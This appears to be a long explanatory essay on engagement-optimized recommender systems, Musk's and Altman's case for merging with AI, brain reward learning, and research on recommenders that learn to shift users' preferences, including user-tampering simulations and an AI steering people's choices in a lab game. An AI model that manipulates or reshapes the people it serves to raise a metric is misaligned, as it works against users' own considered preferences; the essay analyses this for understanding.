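# Engagement-optimized AI, human reward learning and the case for merging with AI

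## The proposal that AI should serve human drives

Merging with AI is a proposal for keeping humans in control of advanced AI, or at least alongside it. People would join their minds to the AI, in most versions through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Two of the proposal's best-known advocates are Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with Musk and others. Musk defends the proposal with an analogy to the brain. Old parts of the brain produce drives such as hunger, fear and lust. The cortex, the outer layer on which planning and language mostly depend, is far more capable, but Musk says it spends most of its effort satisfying those drives. A much more capable AI might then serve human drives in the same way.

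Much of the AI that people use every day seems to do the opposite. A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees, such as the next video in a feed. Companies commonly tune these systems for engagement, which is product use measured by clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. If that tuning also changes what users want, then AI is training human drives toward a company's objective (the quantity the company built the system to increase), the reverse of Musk's hope that human drives would train the AI. Whether this happens, and how much it would damage the case for merging, depends first on what exactly that hope is.

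### Musk's third layer

Musk described the idea in 2016 at the Code Conference, a yearly technology industry meeting. He feared that superintelligent AI would leave people in the position of pets, and Business Insider's *Elon Musk thinks we need to add a layer of digital intelligence* quotes him as disliking the prospect of life as a house cat. His remedy, reported in Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains* (2016), was to give people a digital layer "above the cortex". It would work with the rest of the person as the cortex already works with the limbic system, a loose name for a group of structures deep in the brain involved in emotion and motivation. Musk added that people are already cyborgs, because phones and the internet extend their abilities, and that the bottleneck is output, because people take in a great deal but can type and talk only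 so fast. Elsewhere, as quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he has called phones, computers and watches a "digital tertiary layer", and "tertiary layer" became his usual name for devices or AI regarded as a third layer of the mind.

Two years later, on Joe Rogan's podcast, Musk said that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system", though people may think that the thinking part of them is in charge, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. He said an AI layer could join this arrangement if it were symbiotic with the other layers and its link to the cortex had enough bandwidth that the AI did not in effect split off. If billions of people had such a layer, he said, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will". But in the same conversation he said flatly that people will not control AI. He recommended merging with it, on the principle "If you can't beat it,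 join it", as probably the best scenario for humans.

Elon Musk made the analogy most bluntly in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, titled *Elon Musk*. He said that in the brain "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", though one would expect the reverse. As evidence, he said people have put a stupendous amount of thought into having sex with no intention of reproducing, because it makes the limbic system happy. He took some comfort from the fact that the two layers get along despite differing enormously in intelligence, and he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either one. Perhaps, he reasoned, a digital superintelligence could coexist with both. He put the chance of a merger through Neuralink at "above zero percent" and expected it to improve as the company progressed.

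In the same interview, Fridman asked whether the brain or the machine would adapt once engineers had connected them. Musk answered that the machine would do almost all of the adapting, because the machine side is "far more malleable" and the brain is not very plastic. He was talking about electrodes and signals, but the hope that AI will serve human drives depends on a similar assumption about desires, that they will stay roughly the same while the AI adapts to them. If drives can change too, a system could close the gap between what people want and what it supplies by changing what they want.

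In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Fridman asks what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. Musk replies that there is "some argument for humans as a source of will". In his account, the limbic system provides the will to do something, the cortex works out how, and phones and computers add their own processing. His example is dating apps, which he estimates devote gigawatts of computing to helping people find sex. A benign AI might add another layer, "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

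Fridman objected that the will involves more than the limbic system, since people also want power, and some want to relieve suffering. Musk thought the desire for power was limbic too, but he granted that some people want to relieve suffering, and he described his own goal of understanding the universe as "fairly cerebral". This concession is significant because what people want on reflection differs from what they feel drawn to do in the moment, and an AI that pleased only the limbic system could ignore much of what they want on reflection. Musk's "source of will" therefore covers more than his "limbic system" does, and he switches between the two without settling which one the AI should serve.

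His public position has also shifted. In 2018 he told Rogan that humanity felt like "the biological bootloader for AI". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He had long used the phrase as a warning, but in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he said humanity's success could lie in spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He continued to voice concern about AI safety. A bootloader no longer controls the computer once the main system is running, so this hope differs from the hope that human drives will keep supplying the will.

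### How simple circuits can direct a capable learner

Neuroscience gives the analogy some support. The account closest to Musk's comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into the neocortex, which runs a very general algorithm for learning and planning, and structures beneath it, which supply training signals, the feedback that adjusts a learner's later behavior. About a year later, Byrnes revised the division so that only the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the signals, and nearly all the rest of the brain is part of the learner.

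His working example is fear of spiders. The midbrain has its own small visual system, the superior colliculus, which crudely detects a dark, scuttling shape without needing the concept of a spider. It then sends a signal that makes the eyes turn toward the shape, the heart speed up and the body flinch. The neocortex receives its own view of the spider along with the sensations of the racing heart, and learns to connect them. After that, the mere thought of a spider may be enough to make the heart race.

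Shame in front of an admired colleague is harder to explain, because no innate circuit could contain the concept "admired colleague". That concept forms during a person's life, in neurons whose location the genome cannot fix in advance. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes supposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from the learning part of the brain and learns to predict one innate response, such as goosebumps, crying or flight. Connections that improve the prediction survive and the others weaken. After enough experience, an abstract thought can activate an assessor and trigger its innate response, which then shapes what the person learns next.

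Some findings fit the scheme. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex fairly uniform. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the remembered song of an older tutor, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The bird's brain computes this reward from memory and social setting, without food or any other external reward. These findings don't test the Thought Assessors themselves, however, and the *Asterisk* essay, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

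Byrnes's account supports Musk's main point, that fairly simple and mostly fixed circuits can set the direction of a much more capable learner. But these old circuits work mostly through feedback, which shapes what the cortex seeks over years, rather than through the orders that "control" suggests. The cortex also influences the circuits. Someone who deliberately calms down alters their own hormones, which strengthens an innate reaction of safety and makes it easier to stay calm. Exposure therapy can gradually reduce a fear of spiders. So for an AI to relate to human drives as the cortex does, the drives would have to supply its training signal, and a fast connection between brain and computer would not be enough.

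### Prediction errors, wanting and liking

The best-studied training signal in the brain concerns reward. The reward circuitry, the systems that signal reward and drive learning from it, includes dopamine neurons in the midbrain and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain to which many of them project. Some of these neurons respond much like a quantity that computer scientists use in reinforcement learning, the kind of learning in which actions followed by reward become more likely. The quantity is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

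δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the learner expects from a given state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A positive δ raises the value of the state the learner has just left and the probability that it will repeat the action it took there, while a negative δ lowers both.

Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice, worth r = 1, always follows. Let γ be 0.9. At first the animal has not learned that the light predicts juice, so V(light) = 0, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With repetition V(light) rises to 1. The juice, now fully predicted, produces no error (1 + 0 − 1 = 0), so the animal learns nothing new from it. The error now occurs when the light comes on, where it equals 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0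 + 0 − 1 = −1.

None of this measures enjoyment, which neuroscientists call "liking" and distinguish from "wanting", the motivation to pursue something. Dopamine has more to do with wanting. The psychologist Kent Berridge and colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food, but they still responded to sugar on the tongue with the usual licking movements. People with addictions can show the opposite pattern, strongly craving a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

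An AI that makes the limbic system "happy", in Musk's phrase, could be giving people experiences they enjoy or things they feel driven to pursue. A product might be very good at getting people to pursue it, which is what engagement figures measure, while giving them little enjoyment.

Musk's anatomy also needs correcting. The idea of a newer rational brain on top of a primitive emotional one goes back to the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who in the 1960s proposed a "triune brain" that evolved by adding layers: a reptilian core, then a limbic system, then a neocortex. Comparative anatomists have abandoned the strict version. Fish, reptiles and birds have counterparts of regions that MacLean thought mammals had added, and the old regions kept evolving as the newer ones grew. The limbic system is also not a clearly defined unit. Textbooks usually include the hippocampus and the amygdala in it,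 and both belong to the part of the brain that Byrnes's revised scheme assigns to the learner. The analogy can still hold, but only as a claim about circuits that supply signals and circuits that learn from them, regardless of which evolved first.

Researchers also dispute whether dopamine acts as a direct teaching signal in the cortex. The evidence that prediction errors drive learning is strongest for the striatum, where dopamine fibers are dense. Much of the cortex has far fewer of them, and in the prefrontal cortex dopamine lingers longer after release, which makes it harder to see how it could mark the exact moment of an error. The cortex may instead learn largely by predicting its own inputs, while dopamine affects which of the resulting plans a person acts on. There may also be many dopamine signals rather than the single one in the formula. According to *Asterisk*, the fruit fly has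 about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to different compartments of the fly's center for associative learning. On any of these views, old circuits still help determine what an animal pursues, but it would be a mistake to treat human drives as a single quantity that an AI could measure or a company could adjust.

### Merging advocates on influence in the other direction

Advocates of merging have themselves described AI acting on human drives. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that the merge had already begun, citing software's influence on people. He said that phones tell their owners what to do and when, search engines decide what people think, and "social media feeds determine how we feel". He added that the algorithms "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", in ways no human could have worked out. He included himself among those affected,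 writing that he had become badly addicted to the internet before making a real effort to fight it. In a footnote, he said he was angry more often than before and "chasing the dual dopamine hits of likes and outrage".

Altman nevertheless concluded that a merge was probably the best case. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better for humans and AI to form one team whose members care about each other's well-being. The alternative he offered was that humanity would serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He thought a merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or simply everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He saw the power of feeds over their users as a sign that the merge was under way and a reason to take it seriously. But in his account of feeds, the will starts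 with whoever sets the algorithm's target, whereas Musk describes it as starting in the limbic system and passing outward to the devices.

Musk had noticed part of this by 2018, when he told Rogan that the success of online systems depends on how strongly they resonate with the limbic system: "The more limbic resonance, the more engagement." He interpreted this as human drives shaping the machine, and described the contents of the internet, including hate and fear, as a projection of the limbic system. That interpretation is partly right, since people did write the posts, but it leaves out the company that measures the engagement and decides what to do with the measurements.

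Altman (2025) was harsher about feeds in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. He called them an example of misaligned AI, meaning AI that works toward something other than what people want. He wrote that feeds are very good at detecting short-term preferences and keep people scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". Aligned AI, by his standard, would pursue what people collectively "really want over the long-term", which is much closer to considered preferences than to keeping the limbic system happy. But he still expected people to merge with AI. In the same essay he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", imagined high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces arriving within about a decade, and predicted that at least some people would choose to "plug in".

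That September, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video. Altman wrote in the announcement that it was easy to imagine such a product becoming an "RL-optimized slop feed" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). He said most users should feel, looking back over six months, that Sora had made their lives better, and promised that OpenAI would change or withdraw the app if they did not. He also promised that OpenAI would help users doom-scroll and be angry if that was what they truly wanted. It is unclear how the company could keep both promises to the same person. The announcement gave no data on how users were faring, and Altman's remarks about feeds in general rest on introspection and observation, so they cannot establish whether engagement-tuned systems change what people want. They do show that a leading advocate of merging considers the danger real, including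 in his own products.

Musk put the point more crudely in an X post quoted by Futurism, writing that "AI is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system." In video games, to "one-shot" an opponent is to defeat it with a single blow. He predicted that AI would nonetheless raise the birth rate, adding, "we're gonna program it that way." The New York Times journalist Kate Conger dated the birth-rate prediction to August 2025. Her article *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* reported that a month earlier Musk's company xAI had released two flirtatious companion chatbots that give users points for long conversations. The post reads partly as a joke, and Musk offered no argument for it. Read literally, however, it describes the AI's designers choosing an outcome and the limbic system yielding to it, the reverse of the arrangement he had described to Fridman the year before. EconoTimes'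 *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) reported that on October 19, 2026, he wrote that he might be among the people whom "super persuasive super intelligences" would one-shot.

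## What it means for one system to train another

People and the feeds they use change each other. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a loop in which a recommender trained on past engagement alters what people see next, what they see alters what they do, and the record of what they did becomes new training data. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) adds that people and machines now change each other faster than ever before, partly because companies can retrain the software with little or no human oversight. Musk is therefore right that human drives shape the machine, and critics of feeds are right that the machine shapes human drives. Deciding which one trains the other requires a stricter definition of training than mutual influence.

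B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape the behavior of rats and pigeons, described a cartoon about this ambiguity in *A Case History in Scientific Method* (1956). In it, a laboratory rat boasts that it has conditioned the experimenter to drop in food every time it presses a bar. Skinner partly agreed, because he thought such research changed the experimenter's behavior more than any animal's. But the experimenter still controls the study, having built the box, and can decide which presses earn food and stop at any time.

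### Signal, dispositions and objective

The rat and the experimenter differ in who supplies the training signal, whose dispositions (lasting tendencies to want, choose or do things) change, and whose objective decides which changes last. One system trains another toward an objective when it supplies feedback that the other learns from, the other's dispositions change as a result, and that objective determines which changes last.

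A user and a feed change each other. The user's clicks adjust the recommender's settings, and the feed's rewards, such as a funny clip or a friend's reply, shape the user's habits and tastes. But the company's objective determines which changes last in both cases, because engineers keep the settings and designs that raise engagement, along with whatever habits those designs produce in users.

A user can therefore supply all the data a feed learns from and have no say in what it learns to do. Musk's hope that human drives will direct AI is about the objective. The reverse, in which AI trains human drives toward a company's objective, can be called "inversion".

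Human drives still limit what the company can do, because it does not decide what people find rewarding. In a later essay, *Selection by consequences*, Skinner treated human behavior as the joint product of natural selection, which built the species, and reinforcement, which builds each individual's habits. A company that tests designs adds another round of selection. Within those limits, it chooses which rewards to deliver, how often, and after what behavior.

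A laboratory experiment shows how much that choice can matter. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) asked people to choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, and showed them after each choice whether it had earned a reward. An AI assigned the rewards to try to make people prefer a square the researchers had picked in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply assign more to that one.

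The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then trained the AI against this imitation and tested it on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time. In simulations, the AI tended to place the target's rewards where the player would probably find them and use up the other square's rewards when the player would probably not choose it.

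Human choices supplied the data and were also what changed, but the researchers chose the target. In a different game, about dividing gains between two players, they gave the same kind of AI the goal of a fair outcome. The method and the direction of influence were the same, and only the objective was more benign. The squares experiment is weaker evidence about dispositions, because it measured choices only during the game, and a lasting habit would have to continue after it ended.

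### How training differs from persuasion and manipulation

Influence is much broader than training. Rain influences whether people go out, but the rain doesn't depend on how they respond. Persuasion is narrower than influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behavior, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

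Training and manipulation can occur separately. A salesperson who sells one car with one lie has manipulated the buyer without training anybody, while a language app can openly train a user with a streak counter that the user turned on to build a habit. Training also doesn't have to be secret. A user who knows that an app's makers want more scrolling can still acquire the habit. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) objects that people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though both are hard to miss.

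The makers need not intend any particular habit either, because selecting a system by a metric is enough to produce one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender tuned for engagement that nudges people into a long video series. Viewers then keep watching because of the time they have already put in, although no designer planned it.

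Counting manipulative tactics is therefore no substitute for measuring what happens to users. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, finance and health, in studies with 10,101 participants. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behavior changed.

### A worked example

Suppose that V is the value a user has learned to expect from opening an app, and r is the reward that an opening delivers. After each opening, V changes by a tenth of the difference between them:

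V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

The difference r − V is a prediction error, as in the juice example but without the term for future rewards, and 0.1 is the learning rate. Psychologists fit rules of this form to people's choices in the laboratory. *Brain network reconfiguration during reward prediction error processing* uses such a rule and also allows separate learning rates for good and bad surprises.

Let V start at 0.2, and let the operator try two designs. Under the generous design every opening gives r = 1. The first opening raises V by 0.1 × 0.8, to 0.28, and the second raises it to 0.352. Under the sparse design every opening gives r = 0.5, and V climbs to 0.23 and then 0.257. Each opening closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n openings

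V = r − (r − 0.2) × 0.9ⁿ

After ten openings, V is about 0.72 under the generous design and about 0.40 under the sparse one.

To connect V with behavior, assume V is also the probability that the user opens the app at the next idle moment. Out of 1,000 such users, about 721 would then open it under the generous design and 395 under the sparse one. The operator keeps whichever design yields more openings, so the generous design stays, along with the stronger habit it produced. Users' brains learned that habit by their ordinary rule, and the operator only had to count openings, without knowing the rule or measuring V.

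An operator with many users can try several designs and keep the one that works, which is easier than designing from theory because the theory has to be right. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* used simulated learners to study reward schedules like those in the squares game, with equal rewards on both sides. A schedule optimized for the correct model of the learner drew 64% of choices to the target, one based on rough intuition drew 55%, and one optimized for the wrong model drew only 53%.

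In the example, r doesn't have to be good for the user. It can be high because the items are better, or because the app times its notifications well. In an international contest built on the same kind of task, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem drew participants to one option by giving its rewards an easily tracked pattern (*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, 2025). The pattern broke off whenever a participant tried the other option. Participants chose the patterned option 69.8% of the time, although both options had the same number of rewards available. Those who chose fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6. Participants had been told to collect as many rewards as possible, so the preference worked against their goal.

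The result also suggests that the rule for V is too simple, since people seem to value regularity in itself. Deliberate thought can also override reinforcement. Sundvall and Dyson (2022, *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*) had people play rock, paper, scissors against computers with exploitable patterns. The players learned to exploit them even when that meant dropping a move that had just won or repeating one that had just lost. So a real user's V may not follow the formula, and a user who notices a habit may resist it.

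### The counterfactual test

The question of whose objective decides is the hardest of the three to answer by observation, because a feed that serves its users and a feed that trains them for advertisers may look alike on an ordinary day. We can tell them apart by asking what each would do if circumstances changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, while a rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

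Their test can show that a system steers people. Showing on whose behalf it steers them also requires asking whether the design would change if users' considered preferences (what they want on reflection) changed, or if the price of attention changed.

In the app example, suppose that finding more rewarding items costs money, so that serving an opening costs 0.5 cents under the generous design and 0.1 cents under the sparse one. The operator counts openings because advertisers pay for them. At 2 cents per opening, 1,000 idle moments earn $10.82 after costs with the generous design and $7.51 with the sparse one. If the price falls to 0.6 cents, the generous design earns $0.72 and the sparse one $1.98, so an operator who wants money switches to the sparse design. The break-even price is just under one cent. If the price stays at 2 cents and all the users come to wish they opened the app less,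 but keep opening it as often, the operator's earnings don't change and it keeps the generous design.

The words "as before" hold behavior fixed, which the test needs in order to isolate considered preferences. If users acted on the wish, openings would fall and the operator might well respond, but to their behavior. A company could approximate the test by finding users who use its product equally but differ in how much they want to use it, and checking whether it serves them differently. The answer may also be a matter of degree. A company whose regretful subscribers eventually cancel has some reason to care about regret, even if it also tracks hours of use.

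The test should cover the people who build and select a system as well as the software. Kenton and colleagues point out that an installed thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as the agent. A recommender whose settings no longer change is in the same position as the thermostat. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates the actions an algorithm takes from the structure of the interaction. Designers and institutions control that structure, including how it frames options or asks for input. A company might fail the test because it chose to use autoplay, even if its ranking algorithm passes.

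A more serious difficulty is that considered preferences can themselves shift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this formally. In the model, s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and θ is the set of parameters of the person's reward function, which scores outcomes. Standard models let the action change only s. Here the next pair (s, θ) depends on the current s, θ and a, so a person can score the same event differently before and after θ changes.

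Kanwal and Tran propose, among other constraints, judging a course of events by whether the person endorses it at the end. Used alone, that standard would favor a system that could train its users to be glad of the result. Judging by the preferences people held beforehand is less open to tampering, but it would count against a teacher who led a reluctant pupil to love music. The best available standard is probably what the person would want on reflection, with good information and without the system's influence, but nobody can observe that directly.

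### A teacher, a dog, a slot machine and a thumbs-down

A teacher supplies feedback, and the student's dispositions change, often for life. If an adult student decides to learn Spanish for hospital work rather than for holidays, a good private tutor changes the lessons, and so trains the student toward the student's own objective. A teacher whose school depends on its exam results may be less flexible, and to that extent trains students toward the school's objective. AI can also train people toward their own objectives, so an AI that trains people is not enough for inversion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used data from 142 people making decisions about exercise prescriptions to train a system that chooses what kind of help to offer. The system's objectives were the accuracy of people's decisions and how much they learned about the task.

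A dog's trainer supplies the treats and chooses the target. A dog that begs successfully also changes its owner's habits, like Skinner's rat, but the owner can stop feeding it at the table, and the dog has no comparable power over the training. If the dog starts to prefer cheese to biscuits, a competent trainer switches to cheese. The training has responded to the dog's preferences, but its target is still a dog that sits on command. Personalized feeds respond to users' tastes in much the same way, which shows only that the operator knows what works as a reward. The counterfactual test therefore has to be applied to what the system steers people toward, not to the rewards it uses.

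*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between the facts a decision responds to and the things it controls to achieve its objective. In the paper's example, designers want a recommender to fit posts to each user's interests, but do not want it to use polarizing posts to make the user's clicks more predictable.

A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule, and players form habits around it. The machine need not learn anything. The manufacturer and the casino decide which machines stay on the floor based on revenue, so the casino trains the player through the machine. A platform can do the same with software. *BEP-IM* describes a scheme for rewarding drivers who collect data with their vehicles. Its equations grant bonuses on a variable-ratio schedule, keep a running estimate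 of how strongly each driver associates effort with reward, and limit the bonus to whatever amount maximizes the drivers' usefulness to the platform. Drivers may still be content with the arrangement, since many ordinary jobs also involve being trained toward someone else's objective.

A user who presses thumbs-down gives the recommender a training signal, but the operator decides how to use it. If the operator uses it only to help predict engagement, a user who gives a thumbs-down to enraging clips but still watches them to the end may get more of them. If the operator has the recommender remove such clips even when engagement falls, the user's objective determines whether they appear.

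Giving feedback can also change the person who gives it. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports on experiments at Washington University in St. Louis with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants who thought their choices would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, at their own expense, because they were trying to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. No AI rewarded this change in their behavior, and no company selected it to meet an objective.

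### Three meanings of "shaping reward circuitry"

People often say that feeds or chatbots shape the brain's reward circuitry. The claim can mean that a product activates the circuitry, that it changes what the circuitry has learned to value, or that it changes the circuitry's sensitivity or physical structure. These three claims need very different evidence.

Activation is the easiest to show, because comparing a brain scan taken during use with one taken during a neutral task can be enough. But any pleasant experience activates reward circuitry, including food, music, jokes and good news. Even a fact that confirms a stereotype can do so, according to earlier work cited by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues. Activity in the striatum while someone scrolls is therefore compatible with a harmless pastime, and doesn't by itself show that anything about the person has changed.

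The app example shows a change in learned value, because V, the expected value of opening the app, rose while the user's learning rule stayed the same. To show such a change, researchers need to measure people's choices before and after exposure, preferably with exposure assigned at random, and check that the new preference persists once the rewards stop or the setting changes. This is ordinary learning, and a good new café produces it too. When a product causes someone to learn a want, the result is a preference shift. Whether the shift is also part of an inversion depends on whose objective selected it.

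A change in sensitivity would mean that the same reward now has a different effect. To represent it, multiply r by a number ρ that stands for the user's sensitivity:

V ← V + 0.1(ρr − V)

When ρ = 1, this is the original rule. If ρ drops to 0.5, ten openings of the generous design leave V at about 0.40, the same value the sparse design produces in a user with normal sensitivity. Researchers therefore can't tell from records of app use whether an app is less rewarding or its user is less sensitive to reward. To find out, they need a separate task in which they control the rewards.

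*Longitudinal changes in reinforcement learning during smoking cessation* used one such task. Participants saw a cartoon face for a tenth of a second and judged whether its mouth was short or long, a difference of 1.5 millimeters. Correct answers for one of the two lengths earned points three times as often, which nobody told the participants. People tend to drift toward the answer rewarded more often, and the size of the drift measures their responsiveness to reward. Researchers can repeat the task as people give up smoking to track changes within the same person.

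Studies that measure people repeatedly also need a comparison group, because people change with practice. *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* compared active training with a sham version in people with a reduced capacity for interest or pleasure. The odds of repeating a choice that had just paid off rose 2.61-fold in the active group and 1.41-fold in the sham group. Without the sham group, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the training. The remaining difference still does not establish that the circuitry itself became more sensitive, because a better strategy could produce the same behavior.

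Showing that use changes the brain's structure requires scans of receptors, tissue or connections in the same people before and after a period of use, along with a comparison group. If heavy and light users are scanned only once, any differences between them may have come first and made some people more likely to become heavy users.

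## Why optimizing for engagement can reward changing the user

A company that tunes a product for engagement wants people to use it for longer or visit more often. Changing the users can be one way to achieve this, though companies don't usually set out to do it. Whether the software ends up changing them depends largely on how far into the future engagement counts in its training or testing.

### A thirty-day example

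Suppose a recommender can fill a user's feed with one of two kinds of content. The user spends 10 minutes a day on content A for as long as the feed offers it. Content B appeals less at first, and the user spends 6 minutes a day on it. But after five days of B, the user's tastes have shifted, and from the sixth day the user spends 14 minutes a day on it.

A recommender that plans one day ahead shows A, because A yields 10 minutes that day and B yields 6. It makes the same choice every day, so the user never gets B and the company never learns that B would later yield 14 minutes a day. Over 30 days, A yields 30 × 10 = 300 minutes and B yields 5 × 6 + 25 × 14 = 380, so a recommender that plans over the whole month shows B. B is 20 minutes behind after five days, catches up on day 10, and stays ahead after that.

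The software can learn to do this without a concept of taste. Suppose it learns from records that include some users who happened to get B for a few weeks. Those users watched little for a few days, then a lot for many days. A learning rule that credits each recommendation with the viewing that follows will raise its estimate of B's value, and the recommender will show B more often. More users' tastes then shift, and their viewing confirms the estimate. An engineer will see from the results that B does well over a month, but can't tell why from the viewing minutes alone.

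Many learners have no fixed end date and instead discount later rewards by a factor γ, as in the formula for the reward prediction error. In the example, B yields 4 fewer minutes a day than A for five days and 4 more minutes a day afterwards. With no end date, B has the higher discounted total whenever γ⁵ is greater than one half, or a daily γ above about 0.87. At 0.9 the recommender shows B, and at 0.85 it shows A. An engineer who adjusts γ for an unrelated reason could determine whether the system shifts people's tastes.

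Now suppose the operator subtracts 100 minutes from the recommender's total for causing the shift. B's total for the month falls to 280, and the recommender goes back to A. Any penalty above 80 minutes would have the same effect. But B keeps gaining 4 minutes a day on A, so a one-time penalty isn't enough if the plan is long. Even with the 100-minute penalty, B's total is higher than A's from day 36 onward. A penalty of 4 minutes for every day after the shift would keep A ahead over any period.

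The arithmetic is the same whether B is conspiracy videos or chess lessons, and the penalty would block both.

### The user as part of the state

Reinforcement learning describes a problem by its states, the actions available in each state, the rewards, and how actions lead from one state to the next. When engineers apply it to a feed, the user becomes part of the state. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, give an example in *PrefRec*. Their state includes fixed facts about a user, such as age, and changing ones, such as how often the user likes or shares videos.

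The researchers wanted people to visit more often and consume more items per visit, but found it hard to write a reward function for either goal. So they had a "teacher", which could be a person or a program, compare two histories of user behavior and prefer the one in which activity rose. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used its scores to train the recommender. They interpret rising activity as satisfaction with the recommendations. But the reward is for a change in the user, and the comparison doesn't show whether activity rose because the user found better videos or because they formed a habit.

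*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses the same sort of causal diagrams as *Agent Incentives* to examine how a recommender can learn to exploit that kind of change. In a simple simulation of media recommendation, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, learned a policy that altered the simulated users' preferences.

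An incentive to change users can exist for a long time without any effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its accuracy by learning more about its users or by changing them to make them easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden when the learner does not act on it, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. A remedy that worked in simple test environments did not work well in the paper's content recommendation experiments.

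*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives these ideas a general form. Since an AI's action can change θ, the parameters of the person's reward function, the instruction to maximize reward is incomplete until someone chooses which θ does the scoring. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning make that choice by default. They count each click when it happens, which amounts to maximizing

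U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where θₜ is whatever the person's parameters are at step t. The paper's example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Under Bob's original preferences the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later exposure at +100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so for any plan of three steps or more the best policy is to expose Bob every time.

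The paper defines the AI's influence on Bob relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In the paper's sense, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it, not just some, makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have under inaction.

The paper also proves a theorem about cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a sufficiently long plan will include the switch. In the thirty-day example, the averages are 14 and 10 minutes, and "sufficiently long" means 11 days.

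Planning over a short horizon can also lead to harmful influence, because some of that influence raises engagement immediately. Clickbait increases viewing today but lowers the user's trust in later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores that later loss, which a system with a longer horizon can take into account. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore remove the incentive to use clickbait while adding an incentive to change the user.

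### Simulated shifts and a penalty for them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences could move around a circle. The users began clustered in one area and tended to adopt preferences that the feed made convenient, a rule adapted from economics. Users chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences were there.

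A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved users' preferences well away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next step, did the same to a lesser degree.

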